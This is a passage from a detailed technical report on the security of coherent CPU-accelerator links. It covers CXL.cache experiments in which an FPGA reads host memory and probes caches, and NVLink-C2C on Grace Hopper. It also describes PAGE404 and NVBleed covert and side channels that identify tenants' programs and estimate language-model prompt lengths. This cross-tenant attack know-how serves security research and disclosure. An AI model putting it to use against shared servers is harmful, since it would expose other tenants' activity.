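The thesis describes this test in only a few sentences and doesn't list the addresses. An experiment that Dörfling ran for a different purpose provides better evidence. The FPGA read the first cache line of every page across nearly all of the server's main memory, and each value matched what the operating system's kernel read at the same address. Dörfling does not restate the IOMMU settings for that run, but the result shows that the card could read far more than a few buffers.

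The evidence comes from a single bachelor's thesis, which tested one FPGA card in one server with the first generation of CXL, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Still, the protocol's design would lead one to expect that the IOMMU would not stop these requests. The test also showed that Intel had not built another check into this processor that would have caught them.

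The experiment does not show how processors from AMD or Arm's licensees, or later Intel models, behave. For the same reason, it does not support Dörfling's broader conclusion that the protocol does not allow memory isolation. The host receives the address in every request and can refuse the request, so a future processor could check addresses without any change to the messages. The thesis itself suggests that hosts could set permissions for each CXL port.

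Intel does not seem to have responded publicly. The thesis mentions an ongoing disclosure to the company about the weak encryption of the controller's design files, not about the access to memory.

The closest thing to a manufacturer's view comes from a talk on CXL.cache that Lucero of AMD gave to Linux developers two days after the date on the thesis. *Kernel CXL Cache (safe) support* (2025) warns in its abstract that the kernel has to prevent a device from reaching host memory outside the virtual machine that controls it. The IOMMU does this for ordinary DMA, but CXL.cache "accesses bring new challenges". In the slides, Lucero recommends that Linux not allow CXL.cache for virtual machines or ordinary programs for now. Lucero reports no measurements, so the talk does not replicate the Lübeck result, but it shows that an engineer at a competing processor company evidently saw the same gap.

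### The Device Trust Level register

Dörfling found one working control. CXL 1.1 defines a register called Device Trust Level, which the operator of the test server sets in the firmware menu before the operating system starts. It has three settings:

| Setting | Effect on CXL.cache requests |
|---|---|
| Trusted | The device can access host memory and memory attached to CXL devices |
| Semi-trusted | The device can access only memory attached to CXL devices |
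| Untrusted | The host aborts all requests |

The FPGA could read host memory only with the first setting, and the other two blocked it as intended. This qualifies the IOMMU result considerably, because the memory is exposed only if an operator has declared CXL devices trusted. But caching host memory is the main purpose of a Type 1 device, and the only setting that permits it also exposes all the memory the FPGA could reach.

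The specification does not make clear whether a semi-trusted device may read memory attached to a different CXL device. Dörfling tried this using a second card with its own memory, and the server blocked the access.

The register's greater weakness is that one setting covers every CXL device in the server. An operator might install a network card from a supplier it trusts and an FPGA that customers can program. If the operator selects the trusted setting so that the network card can cache host memory, the FPGA gets the same access, and the operator can restrict the FPGA only by giving up CXL.cache for both.

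A later version of the standard, CXL 3.0, briefly had a finer control, a trust-level field for the device directly connected to a port. At its most restrictive value, which was also the value after a reset, the port discarded that device's CXL.cache requests. The CXL Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.0* (2023) deprecated the field in April 2023 and removed the corresponding check, without giving a reason. The field could only have admitted or excluded a whole device, not limited it to certain pages.

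According to the test server's firmware menu, CXL devices cannot access pages marked as uncacheable, even under the trusted setting. When Dörfling tried to read an uncacheable location in a PCIe device's configuration space, the data stayed protected, but the whole machine shut down without an error in the kernel's log. The thesis does not investigate the cause, so it is unclear whether reading other uncacheable pages would also shut down the server.

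Memory expanders have no legitimate use for CXL.cache, but Dörfling reasons that a manipulated expander could still send CXL.cache requests, because CXL.cache and CXL.mem share much of their circuitry. The host might accept these requests once an operator has selected the trusted setting for an accelerator. Nobody has tested this on an actual expander, and a host could reject the requests because the device never declared that it could cache.

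### What a device can learn from the host's caches

Programs that share a processor can leak secrets through its caches. Reading a cached line is faster than reading main memory, so an attacker can time a read to tell whether the line was used recently. If the lines a program uses depend on an encryption key, the attacker can sometimes reconstruct the key from which lines were used. Researchers have studied such attacks for many years, mostly with attackers who run code on the same CPU.

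An attacker who can read all of memory does not need timing, as Dörfling acknowledges. Timing would matter if hosts began to restrict which physical addresses a device may use. In the mailing-list discussion of Chen's patch, a Linux developer pointed out that the device could then use lines it is allowed to access to infer the contents of others.

#### Where a line is cached

Dörfling measured what a device can detect by putting a line into one of four states, having the FPGA read it with RdCurr, and counting the clock cycles until the reply arrived. The line was either absent from all the CPU's caches, unmodified in a core's first-level cache, modified in that same cache, or in the last-level cache that all cores share. Dörfling took two million measurements for each state, alternating between states so that background activity would affect them all equally.

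The delays differed clearly between main memory, the first-level cache and the last-level cache. Data came fastest from the last-level cache, although a CPU core gets its data fastest from its own first-level cache. This is probably because a request from outside reaches the shared last-level cache first, and the host needs extra time to fetch a line from an individual core.

A single read by the FPGA took almost the same time for modified and unmodified lines. When the FPGA read the same line repeatedly, unmodified lines took about 30% longer from the second read onwards, longer even than lines in main memory. Modified lines showed no such delay, so an observer could tell whether a program had written to a line or only read it.

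Dörfling could not explain the extra delay but suspects the FPGA caused it. The slow replies came about 40 cycles late, and a lookup in the cache of Intel's controller takes 46 cycles, so the controller may be making an unnecessary lookup. If so, the effect would disappear on a different device. The timing difference between cache levels is more likely to appear on other devices, since the host takes longer to fetch data from farther away.

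For requests that return no data, the device may not need a timer. In CXL 1.1, the host's reply includes two bits, meant for performance monitoring, that indicate whether the line was in the host's cache, in memory attached to the same CPU socket, or in memory attached to another socket. Replies to caching requests also include the MESI state that the device receives, which can hint at whether a CPU core has a copy. Dörfling did not test either of these.

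The thesis contradicts itself on whether CXL.cache reads alter the host's caches. A section titled "Reading cache lines without altering state" reports that these reads bring previously uncached lines into them, whereas under the specification RdCurr leaves cache states unchanged. The thesis does not resolve this, which matters because an observer whose reads alter the cache disturbs what it is trying to measure.

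#### Writing into the last-level cache

The FPGA could also place data in the host's last-level cache. A CPU core could read a line at last-level cache speed after the FPGA wrote it with ItoMWr, but had to wait for main memory after a write with WOWrInv, another CXL.cache request. Wang and colleagues describe the ability to write into the cache as a feature, because it lets the CPU read an accelerator's results quickly.

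Intel processors have long let ordinary PCIe devices write to part of this cache through a feature called Data Direct I/O. The cache consists of many small sets, and each line's address determines its set. On the test server, each set had 15 places, known as ways, and a setting limited device writes to two of them. This stops a device from pushing everything else out of a set, which makes it much harder for the device to observe which sets other programs use.

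Dörfling tested whether the limit also applied to CXL.cache. The FPGA wrote one target line, then kept writing other lines that could compete with it until the target dropped out of the cache. The last-level cache has 16 slices, each with its own sets, and Dörfling could not determine the slice to which an address belonged. On average, therefore, only one write in 16 competed with the target. The expected number of writes before the target dropped out was

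16 × 2 = 32 if the device could use two ways, and

16 × 15 = 240 if it could use all of them.

The target was evicted after about 230 writes, which is consistent with unrestricted access to the set and far above the lower figure. However, Dörfling checked that the setting for device writes was two but did not confirm that ordinary DMA on this server obeyed it. If ordinary DMA did not, the result would not be specific to CXL.

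A device that can fill a whole cache set can, in principle, detect when another program uses that set. The thesis demonstrates the capabilities an attack based on this would need, but it does not attack a victim program or recover a secret. The measurements would also be noisier on a busy server, where many programs use the cache at once, than in the laboratory.

#### Detection, and an untested way to watch a line

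Some defences try to detect cache attacks by using CPU counters to track events such as cache misses. Defences that monitor the attacker's program for suspicious behaviour would miss an attack from a CXL device, because the attacker runs no program on the CPU. Monitoring the victim's program still works. Dörfling confirmed this by having the FPGA repeatedly take ownership of a cache line that a program was using, and the interference showed up in the program's count of cache misses.

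The thesis also proposes a quieter way to observe a program, which remains untested because it requires changes to Intel's controller. A device that owns a cache line receives a snoop whenever a CPU core tries to use that line, so the device could wait for snoops instead of reading repeatedly. The type of snoop would also reveal whether the core was reading or writing, which traditional cache attacks cannot determine.

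The protocol's rules make it plausible that a device could use snoops to spy on a program, but the technique would have limited use. The device must have access to the cache line, which already lets it read the contents and see when they change. Snoops would add a record of when the CPU reads the line, which would mainly be useful when the program legitimately shares that memory with the device.

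### A simple test against Intel TDX

Confidential virtual machines should withstand malicious devices as well as a malicious hypervisor. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypts a confidential virtual machine's private memory, and the processor should return zeros when software outside the protected environment reads it. CXL.cache gives a device an unusually direct path to the host's caches, so Dörfling checked whether a device could read more than ordinary software can.

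The sweep of nearly all main memory mentioned above ran with a protected virtual machine active and covered every page that TDX could have used for private memory. For each page, a kernel module and the FPGA both read the first cache line, and a program compared the results, which always matched. Getting the physical address of a private page from Intel's TDX software would have been more direct, but Dörfling had little experience with TDX and ran out of time.

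The device therefore gained no obvious advantage over the kernel, and it did not obtain the encrypted contents where the kernel read zeros. But the test did not identify which pages were private, and it examined only one of the 64 lines on each page. The order of the reads could also have affected the result, because the kernel module read first, according to the thesis. If that read left a line of zeros in the CPU's cache, the FPGA may have received the cached copy instead of reading memory, and the two values would have matched automatically.

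The test involved no writes. TDX stores an ownership bit for each line of private memory, alongside the error-correction data in main memory. A write from outside should clear that bit, so that the virtual machine can detect the tampering. ItoMWr delivers its data to the last-level cache rather than directly to main memory, and Dörfling does not establish whether the processor would still update the bit correctly.

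## How NVLink-C2C joins CPU and GPU memory

Commercial AI servers already use NVLink-C2C, rather than CXL.cache, as a coherent link between CPU and accelerator. With both links, the device obtains physical addresses through ATS and uses them to access CPU memory one cache line at a time. NVIDIA has published much less about NVLink-C2C than the CXL Consortium has about CXL, and researchers can't plug an FPGA card into it as Dörfling did with CXL. Independent groups have therefore worked out much of its behaviour from timing measurements on finished machines.

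### A GPU load from CPU memory

Suppose a program on Grace Hopper allocates a buffer with malloc, the standard allocation function in C, and a CPU thread fills it. As in the earlier examples, the buffer's page is at virtual address 0x4000 and host physical address 0x7A3C2000, this time in the Grace CPU's memory. A GPU thread then reads 0x4040. Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, describe what follows:

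1. The GPU looks for the data in its own caches and does not find it.
2. It looks for the virtual address in its TLBs. If it finds a stored translation, it goes straight to step 5.
3. Otherwise, a translation unit in the GPU sends a request over NVLink-C2C to the SMMU in the Grace CPU.
4. The SMMU walks the process's page table, which is in CPU memory, and returns the physical address. The GPU stores it in a TLB.
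5. The GPU's memory management unit sends a read for physical address 0x7A3C2040 over the link.
6. The CPU side returns the data, and the GPU caches it.

Because the CPU and GPU share this page table, the program does not have to register the buffer with the GPU first. Malloc initially reserves only addresses, so a page may not have physical memory yet. If it doesn't, the SMMU raises a page fault, and the operating system assigns a free page from the memory of whichever processor touched the address first.

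Published figures differ on how much data a GPU read fetches from CPU memory. Schieffer and colleagues give a minimum of 128 bytes, but Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, measured 32. When one GPU thread stepped through CPU memory 16 bytes at a time, slow and fast reads alternated, because each slow read fetched 32 bytes from CPU memory and the next read found its data already in the GPU's first-level cache. Both figures can be right, because NVIDIA GPUs can fill a 128-byte cache line in 32-byte pieces.

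How long the GPU keeps the data also matters, since a device can withhold a modified line from the host only while it holds that line. In *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, Fusco, Khalilov and colleagues (2024) timed GPU reads over buffers of increasing size. Reads of buffers that fit in the GPU's small first-level cache were equally fast wherever the data came from. For larger buffers, the GPU's second-level cache helped only if the data was in GPU memory. Hopper therefore seems to cache host memory only in its first-level caches, which would leave it fewer lines to withhold than a CXL accelerator with a large coherent cache. However, the test covers a GPU with its normal settings, and altered firmware might behave differently.

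### The CPU's path into GPU memory

The operating system treats GPU memory as a second NUMA node, a region of ordinary memory closer to one processor than to another. Wang and colleagues explain that CPU programs access it with normal load and store instructions.

If a GPU thread touched a page first, the page's entry in the shared table contains a physical address in GPU memory. When a CPU core later reads the page, the core translates the address itself, without ATS, and the request crosses NVLink-C2C to the GPU's memory. According to NVIDIA, Grace can cache GPU memory line by line, and the system doesn't have to move a page for either processor to access the other's memory.

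Programs can also place data in GPU memory deliberately, using the standard Linux tools for choosing a NUMA node. A compromised GPU could read that data from its own memory without sending the CPU a request, so no check on the CPU's side of the link could prevent it.

### How a PCIe GPU moves pages instead

On a PCIe GPU, the CPU and GPU have separate page tables, and software makes their memories look like one. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe how this works for managed memory, which programs allocate through a special function in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. When the GPU finds no translation for an address, it writes a record to a fault buffer and interrupts the CPU. NVIDIA's driver reads the record, updates the CPU's page table and uses the GPU's copy engines to transfer the page. The GPU then updates its page table and repeats the failed instruction.

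Linux's Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) extends this method to memory allocated with malloc, so an access that would otherwise fail triggers a page transfer. A program can also lock pages in CPU memory and register them with the driver. NVIDIA warns that the registration calls are slow and prevent the pages from moving.

The superchips still support managed memory, but fault handling can slow programs that use it. Graddon and colleagues ran a simple streaming program on GB200 over 256 MB of managed memory that the CPU had filled. The first run, which included the faults and transfers, processed data at 14.1 GB/s. When the program moved the data into GPU memory before the timed run, it processed data at 4,606 GB/s.

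On a PCIe GPU, NVIDIA's driver helps make each page available. On Grace Hopper, the driver connects a process to the GPU once, and the process's GPU threads can then access every page in its page table, with the permissions set there. The SMMU answers the GPU's requests for ordinary memory directly from that table, and the operating system's normal handler deals with faults.

### The page tables that the GPU keeps

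Grace Hopper has not abolished the GPU's own page table. Schieffer and colleagues locate this table in GPU memory, where only the GPU can access it, and give its page size as 2 MB. The kind of allocation determines which table the GPU uses:

| Allocation | Location of the data | Source of the GPU's translation | Page size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory (malloc) | CPU or GPU memory, usually depending on first touch | SMMU, through ATS | 4 or 64 KB |
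| Locked CPU memory (cudaMallocHost) | CPU memory | SMMU, through ATS | 4 or 64 KB |
| Managed memory (cudaMallocManaged), while in CPU memory | CPU memory | SMMU, through ATS | 4 or 64 KB |
| Managed memory, while in GPU memory | GPU memory | GPU's own table | 2 MB |
| GPU-only memory (cudaMalloc) | GPU memory | GPU's own table | 2 MB |

GPU-only memory is the only kind that CPU code cannot access directly. A program can therefore keep its working data there, outside the shared address space, and use the link only for other data.

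According to NVIDIA's white paper, a GPU in a server with several superchips needs another table, the "NVLink page table", to address the memory of other superchips on the same NVLink network. A related feature, Extended GPU Memory (EGM), lets GPU threads use CPU memory across the whole network. A system with 32 superchips has up to 19.5 TB of memory in total.

AMD's MI300A instead has one physical memory for both processors but two page tables. Its GPU can read only its own table, which Linux synchronizes with the CPU's table through HMM (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025, *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*).

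### Bandwidth and latency

NVIDIA gives the bandwidth of NVLink-C2C on Grace Hopper as 900 GB/s, a figure that adds both directions together. Fusco and colleagues explain how the hardware reaches it. Each chip has ten links with nine data signals each, and each signal transfers 40 gigabits per second:

10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 gigabits per second = 450 GB/s in each direction.

A GPU that only reads CPU memory can therefore use at most half of the advertised figure. Independent measurements, in GB/s, range from close to this limit to far below it:

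| Test | GH200 | GB200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU reads CPU memory | about 419 | not tested | Fusco and colleagues |
| GPU writes CPU memory | about 378 | not tested | Fusco and colleagues |
| CPU reads GPU memory | about 239 | not tested | Fusco and colleagues |
| CPU writes GPU memory | about 288 | not tested | Fusco and colleagues |
| GPU runs a streaming calculation on CPU memory | 345 | 304 | Graddon and colleagues |
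| Copy from CPU to GPU memory | 375 | not tested | Schieffer and colleagues |
| Copy from GPU to CPU memory | 297 | not tested | Schieffer and colleagues |
| Copy from CPU to GPU memory | 130 | 211 | Graddon and colleagues |
| Copy from GPU to CPU memory | 67 | 193 | Graddon and colleagues |

Fusco and colleagues report the first four GH200 figures as percentages of the 450 GB/s limit, converted here to GB/s. Their result for GPU reads is close to NVIDIA's estimate from before the chip existed. Evans, an NVIDIA engineer, predicted 429 GB/s for reads and 407 GB/s for writes in *NVIDIA Grace*, a presentation at the 2022 Hot Chips conference.

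The copy results depend heavily on software, which probably explains why two groups got such different figures for the same model of superchip. Fusco and colleagues found an extreme case in which NVIDIA's standard copy function transferred data from ordinary CPU memory to GPU-only memory at 415 GB/s, but to ordinary memory located on the GPU at only 4.2 GB/s. The second transfer was slower because the function switched to a method that runs on the CPU.

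GB200 was 12% slower than GH200 when the GPU worked directly on CPU memory, although it copied data faster in both directions. Graddon and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They used only one of GB200's two GPUs, so traffic from the second GPU does not explain the difference.

NVIDIA's specification table lists the reported NVLink-C2C bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s for each Vera Rubin superchip, twice that of Grace Hopper. It also lists 65 TB/s for a rack of 36 superchips, which matches 36 × 1.8 = 64.8. Each Vera Rubin superchip has two GPUs, so an equal split would give each GPU 900 GB/s, the same as Hopper. These figures are specifications, not measurements.

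Such speeds matter to an attacker who wants to search memory rather than fetch a known address. If a compromised GPU could read all 480 GB of Grace's memory at 419 GB/s, one pass would take

480 / 419 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

Fusco and colleagues measured latency on GH200 by following a chain of memory locations, each containing the address of the next. The processor cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, so the test measures the delay of a single access. A CPU core took as long to read GPU memory as a GPU thread took to read CPU memory.

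The GB200 study has no equivalent test of single accesses. It instead measured how long the CPU and GPU take to work on the same 1 GB of data in turn. Graddon and colleagues fitted the total time, in milliseconds, to a fixed cost plus a cost for each of R passes by the GPU:

- **Data stays in CPU memory:** 55.09 + 5.119 × R
- **Program copies the data to GPU memory:** 60.07 + 0.415 × R

Direct access and copying take almost the same time for one pass, about 60 ms. Copying is faster from the second pass on, and after 32 passes the totals are about 219 ms for direct access and 73 ms for copying. Direct access over the link therefore suits data that the GPU uses once, while frequently used data belongs in GPU memory. Grace Hopper's automatic migration of busy pages takes advantage of this difference.

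NVLink-C2C latency should be easier to observe on newer chips. The Linux patch *perf: add NVIDIA Tegra410 C2C PMU* adds counters for read and write latency over the link on the Tegra410, an NVIDIA processor newer than Grace.

### What keeps processes apart

Several processes can use one GPU at once, and each should reach only its own memory. On the CPU side, this separation starts with the PASID, the process identifier in a translation request. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Shared Virtual Addressing (SVA) with ENQCMD*, the kernel connects a device to a process by allocating a PASID and linking it to the process's page table. The kernel then tracks changes to that table so that it can invalidate translations stored in the device. The documentation's example is an Intel accelerator, but NVIDIA's driver makes the same kernel call.

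The GPU has to attach the right PASID to each request. It runs each program in a context, roughly its equivalent of a process. According to an NVIDIA manual for Volta, an earlier GPU generation, a context's memory-management state defines the virtual address space it uses. Hopper presumably works similarly. GPU code supplies virtual addresses but does not choose the address space in which the hardware looks them up.

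Suppose a malicious GPU program tries to read another tenant's encryption key at host physical address 0x12345000. The program can therefore use that number only as a virtual address in its own process's page table. If its process shares a read-only page with another process, the page permissions should also stop the program from writing to that page.

This protection depends on four components:

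- **The operating system** has to keep the page tables correct and invalidate old translations.
- **The SMMU** has to use the table that belongs to the PASID and return the correct permissions.
- **NVIDIA's driver** has to connect each GPU context to the right process.
- **The GPU's hardware and firmware** have to send the right PASID, keep different processes' translations apart, obey the permissions and discard translations when the host invalidates them.

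Tenants on a shared GH200 also depend on the same copy of the GPU driver. NVIDIA's vGPU technology gives each tenant a separate guest driver, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that it does not support Arm platforms. The strongest separation they found for tenants sharing one GPU was giving each tenant a container with its own MIG partition. These containers share the host's kernel and GPU driver.

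An operator can also assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* lists the Linux kernel changes that both host and guest need for SMMU virtualization on Grace. The SMMU then combines the guest's translation with the hypervisor's and gives the GPU a host physical address. Software in the virtual machine cannot use this address to escape, because its GPU programs supply only virtual addresses, but a GPU with compromised firmware might be able to use it that way.

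Grace also supports Arm's Memory Partitioning and Monitoring, which divides cache capacity and memory bandwidth among jobs. This limits how much one job slows another but does not restrict which addresses a job may access.

The host already has to trust the GPU driver, which runs in the kernel and can access the host's memory. Coherence increases the trust the host must place in the GPU itself. With a PCIe GPU that does not use ATS, a correctly configured IOMMU confines even malicious firmware to the pages mapped for the device. On Grace Hopper, that confinement depends on how the CPU handles physical addresses that arrive over NVLink-C2C.

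### Does the CPU check the addresses it receives?

NVIDIA does not appear to have published an answer. According to its documents, Grace has a version 3.1 SMMU, the GPU uses ATS, and hardware keeps the two processors' caches coherent. The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* describes a traffic counter on the CPU side of the link. On Grace Hopper, it captures "GPU ATS translated or EGM traffic", so some requests reach the CPU with addresses already translated. EGM is listed separately, which suggests that its requests obtain their addresses in some other way. It is also unclear which component authorises them.

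Schieffer et al. and Fusco et al. both report that NVLink-C2C's coherence protocol is Arm's Coherent Hub Interface, which Arm designed to connect processors and caches within a chip. An NVIDIA employee co-wrote the second paper, so this is more than an outside guess. As with CXL.cache, coherence does not determine whether a device may access a particular line.

There is some reason to suspect that the CPU checks little. In a Linux patch from May 2026, Chen describes certain NVIDIA GPUs and network devices as "pre-CXL". They do not present themselves to software as CXL devices but have many of the same properties, and they need ATS even when the operating system has set the IOMMU to bypass translation for them. If the host also handles NVLink-C2C traffic like CXL.cache traffic, it may check only that the device is allowed to use ATS before accepting the physical addresses it sends. Under full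 ATS, an SMMU makes no further check, even with ATSCHK enabled.

This is still an inference, because NVIDIA designed both ends of the link and could have built a filter into either chip without documenting it. The Lübeck result cannot show whether such a filter exists, because it concerns an Intel processor and a different link. Dörfling could choose the physical address in each request because he programmed the FPGA. A researcher would need control of the GPU's firmware to repeat the experiment on Grace Hopper, or a hardware flaw that lets ordinary GPU code send a chosen physical address. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

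The answer also matters for devices other than GPUs. Chen notes in *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices*, the cover letter to the same patches, that NVIDIA's CX10 family on NVLink-C2C is now on the "pre-CXL" list. These appear to be network devices, which would have to process data from other machines, including hostile ones.

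## Page migration on Grace Hopper and the leaks it opens

Whether a compromised GPU could read arbitrary CPU memory over NVLink-C2C remains untested, but researchers have found a smaller leak between tenants who share one Grace Hopper superchip. The leak comes from the mechanism that moves frequently used pages from CPU memory into the faster GPU memory. An attacker can exploit it with an ordinary GPU program and needs no compromised firmware or knowledge of physical addresses.

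### How a page moves

Suppose a GPU program keeps reading the malloc buffer from the earlier examples, which is in the Grace CPU's memory.

1. Each time the GPU fetches data from the buffer over NVLink-C2C, a hardware counter in the GPU goes up by one.
2. When the counter reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU writes a notification to a buffer and interrupts the CPU.
3. NVIDIA's driver reads the waiting notifications in batches. For each, it finds the process concerned and decides where the data should go.
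4. The GPU's copy engines transfer the 64 KB page to GPU memory.
5. The driver clears the counter and turns the interrupt back on.

The GPU program keeps reading from CPU memory until the page has moved, whereas a page fault would have stopped it. The operating system can then reuse the old physical page, so the host again relies on the GPU to discard the outdated translation.

The driver may also fetch neighbouring pages. When a program reads a 2 MB region of 32 pages in order, successive migrations move 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pages. If it reads in random order, the driver fetches the rest of a block once more than half of the block's pages have moved.

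NVIDIA's open-source driver code lets an administrator set the threshold from 1 to 65,535. By default, the driver enables this kind of migration only on systems with ATS, so an ordinary PCIe server would not use it. According to *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025), the mechanism never returns a page to CPU memory because the Grace CPU has no such counters.

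### A pool of 256 counters

NVIDIA does not document how many counters there are or who shares them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked this out in *PAGE404* (accepted at the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). In their basic test, a program read a target page 254 times, two short of the threshold, and then read many other pages, which also needed counters. It then read the target twice more and checked whether the page moved.

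The target page moved as expected when the process read few other pages, but usually stayed where it was when the process read roughly 360 to 380 of them. By then the GPU had reassigned the target's counter and lost its count. The same thing happened when a second process read the other pages, even with the two processes in separate MIG partitions. MIG therefore does not divide the counters between tenants.

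To find the exact structure, the researchers needed pages to keep the same physical address after moving to the GPU and back. Linux normally assigns a new one, so they modified NVIDIA's driver to hold on to the old page. They found 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers a 2 MB range of physical memory, and three functions of the physical address determine its set. The whole pool can thus track

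256 × 2 MB = 512 MB

at a time, about 0.1% of Grace's 480 GB. When a set is full, the GPU reassigns the counter with the lowest value if that value is below 7, and otherwise the least recently used one.

A counter covers 32 pages of 64 KB each, but the driver moves only the page that the GPU read last. The count also persists after the process exits. In one test, a program read a page 128 times and exited, and a new run read it another 128 times. The page moved if another process had kept the GPU in use between the runs. If the GPU had been idle, the driver had reset the counters and the page stayed.

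### What the attacker controls

Nazaraliyev and colleagues place the attacker and the victim in containers that share a GPU driver but run on separate MIG partitions of one GH200. The attacker has no administrator rights and has already gotten onto the victim's machine, which earlier research on cloud services suggests is feasible. The researchers used the modified driver only to study the hardware and ran the attacks without it.

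They built two kinds of attack. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass data across a boundary that should separate them, for example to get a stolen key out of a container with no network access. In a side channel, a spy infers information from the normal activity of a victim that does not cooperate.

### The leak through counter eviction

The covert channel uses the basic test to send bits. The receiver reads one of its own pages almost 256 times, pauses, and then completes the count. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages during the pause to take over the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page stays where it is. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, so the page moves to GPU memory and the receiver uses a new page for the next bit.

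Ordinary programs don't have access to physical addresses, so they can't determine which pages compete for which counters. The researchers solved this by using the 512 MB huge pages that GH200 supports. Each huge page contains 256 ranges of 2 MB, which together map to all 256 counters. If the sender can't determine which set the receiver is using, it can cover all eight.

The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate over messages of 10,000 random bits. Using two sets at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%. At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds to send, while the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than four years.

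In the side-channel attack, the spy watched all eight sets for 50 seconds while a victim ran one of ten small CUDA programs. A classifier identified the program with 94% accuracy. But the researchers had first changed the victims' code to allocate memory with malloc. The spy would observe little from programs that keep their data in GPU-only memory, as much existing CUDA software does. The leak could matter more as more software leaves large data structures in CPU memory.

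### The leak through the driver

The other leak comes from the delay between the 256th read and the page's move. On an otherwise idle machine, the spy can usually make 20 to 30 more reads before the page moves. The delay grows when the driver is handling other tenants' work, because migrations share a work queue with GPU page faults and need locks that memory allocation also uses. A spy who keeps triggering migrations can therefore tell when other tenants start programs, launch work on the GPU or allocate memory.

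As a covert channel, this reached about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only around half of the runs succeeded, because the sender could not control the driver's load precisely. It was more useful for spying, since the victim does not have to use malloc or even the GPU:

| What the spy identified | Leak | Candidates | Best result | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA programs changed to use malloc | Counter eviction | 10 | 94% | 10% |
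| NVIDIA's CUDA sample programs | Driver delay | 25 | 94% | 4% |
| CPU benchmarks (SPEC CPU 2017) | Driver delay | 25 | 89% | 4% |
| Language models | Driver delay | 20 | 94% | 5% |
| The same language models, on another provider's GH200 | Driver delay | 20 | 72% | 5% |

In every row, the spy chose from a fixed list of programs whose traces it had recorded in advance. The researchers had the machines to themselves, so no third tenant added noise. Most of the language models had about a billion parameters or fewer. For the last row, the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, which ran a different driver version. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance.

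The CPU result is the most surprising, and its explanation seems incomplete. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delay to a lock on a process's memory map, which makes the driver wait while a CPU thread in the same process is changing that map. However, Linux keeps a separate lock for each process, so a victim in another container would not hold the spy's lock. The measurements show that a victim can cause some delay for a spy in another container, but the delay may come from another resource that the tenants share.

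#### Estimating the length of a prompt and its answer

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take more time. The spy timed the victim's GPU program from its start to the pattern that marked its end, then converted that time into a number of tokens. On Google's Gemma 3 1B, with 20 different prompts, the estimate of input and output tokens combined was off by 4.6 on average.

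The conditions were favourable. The spy already knew which model was running, and the model handled one prompt at a time. It was also slow. The published running times range from 1.3 seconds for 9 output tokens to 40 seconds for 128, or

(40.0 − 1.3) / (128 − 9) ≈ 0.33 seconds per token.

An error of 4.6 tokens therefore corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. If a server generated tokens ten times as fast and the spy's timing were no more precise, the error would be about 46 tokens. Commercial servers also process many users' requests together and keep the model loaded between requests, which would probably hide the start and end signals the spy relied on.

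### NVIDIA's reply

These attacks gave the spy only the likely identity of a program and roughly how long it ran. None of them read the victim's memory or recovered prompts, answers, model weights or keys. The symposium's reviewers praised the reverse engineering but wrote that recovering a model's input or output would have made the paper stronger. They also found it unclear whether the attacks would work on other architectures.

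Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe a possible refinement. If an attacker's page and a victim's page fall within the same 2 MB range, reads of either page add to the same counter. The attacker could bring the count close to the threshold, let the victim run, and then measure how many more reads are needed to reach it. They put the error in the victim's read count at 5%, but present this as a future attack and do not use it to recover a secret.

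NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attacks work without a shared link because the contention arises in the driver.

NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse-grained fits the published results. Its point about NVLink does not address the mechanism, because the tenants would still share the counters and the driver if the link were divided between them. NVIDIA may have meant that cloud operators should not place untrusted tenants on the same superchip. In that case the attack would have no victims, but MIG would also provide less isolation than NVIDIA advertises.

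### Leaks that need no coherence

Sharing hardware often leaks information, so it matters how much of the leakage is due to the coherent link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) attacked the NVLink connections between GPUs in older servers, where neither CPU coherence nor page migration was involved. Their spy program repeatedly copied 256 bytes from another GPU and timed each copy, which took longer whenever the victim was using the same link.

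This simple method gave a covert channel of 70,590 bits per second with 4.8% errors on V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, much faster than either leak on Grace Hopper. An earlier version of the attack, described in *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024), had reached 45,500 bits per second, also on V100s. The NVBleed spy could also use the timing to identify which of 18 applications was running. On the V100s, its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, was about 97% when the victim used two GPUs and 73% when it used eight.

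NVBleed also reports a separate leak through the performance counters that NVIDIA provides for tuning software. These count bytes on the link, and some include other users' traffic. The researchers rented a machine with four GPUs and divided it between two virtual machines. A spy in one could tell which of 50 cartoon characters the other was rendering, with an F1 score of 89%. The victim's data did not travel over the link that joined the two virtual machines' GPUs, and the paper does not explain why the counters still reflected it. Since 2019, NVIDIA has offered a driver patch that can restrict the counters to administrators, but a tenant who controls a virtual machine can install an older driver in it.

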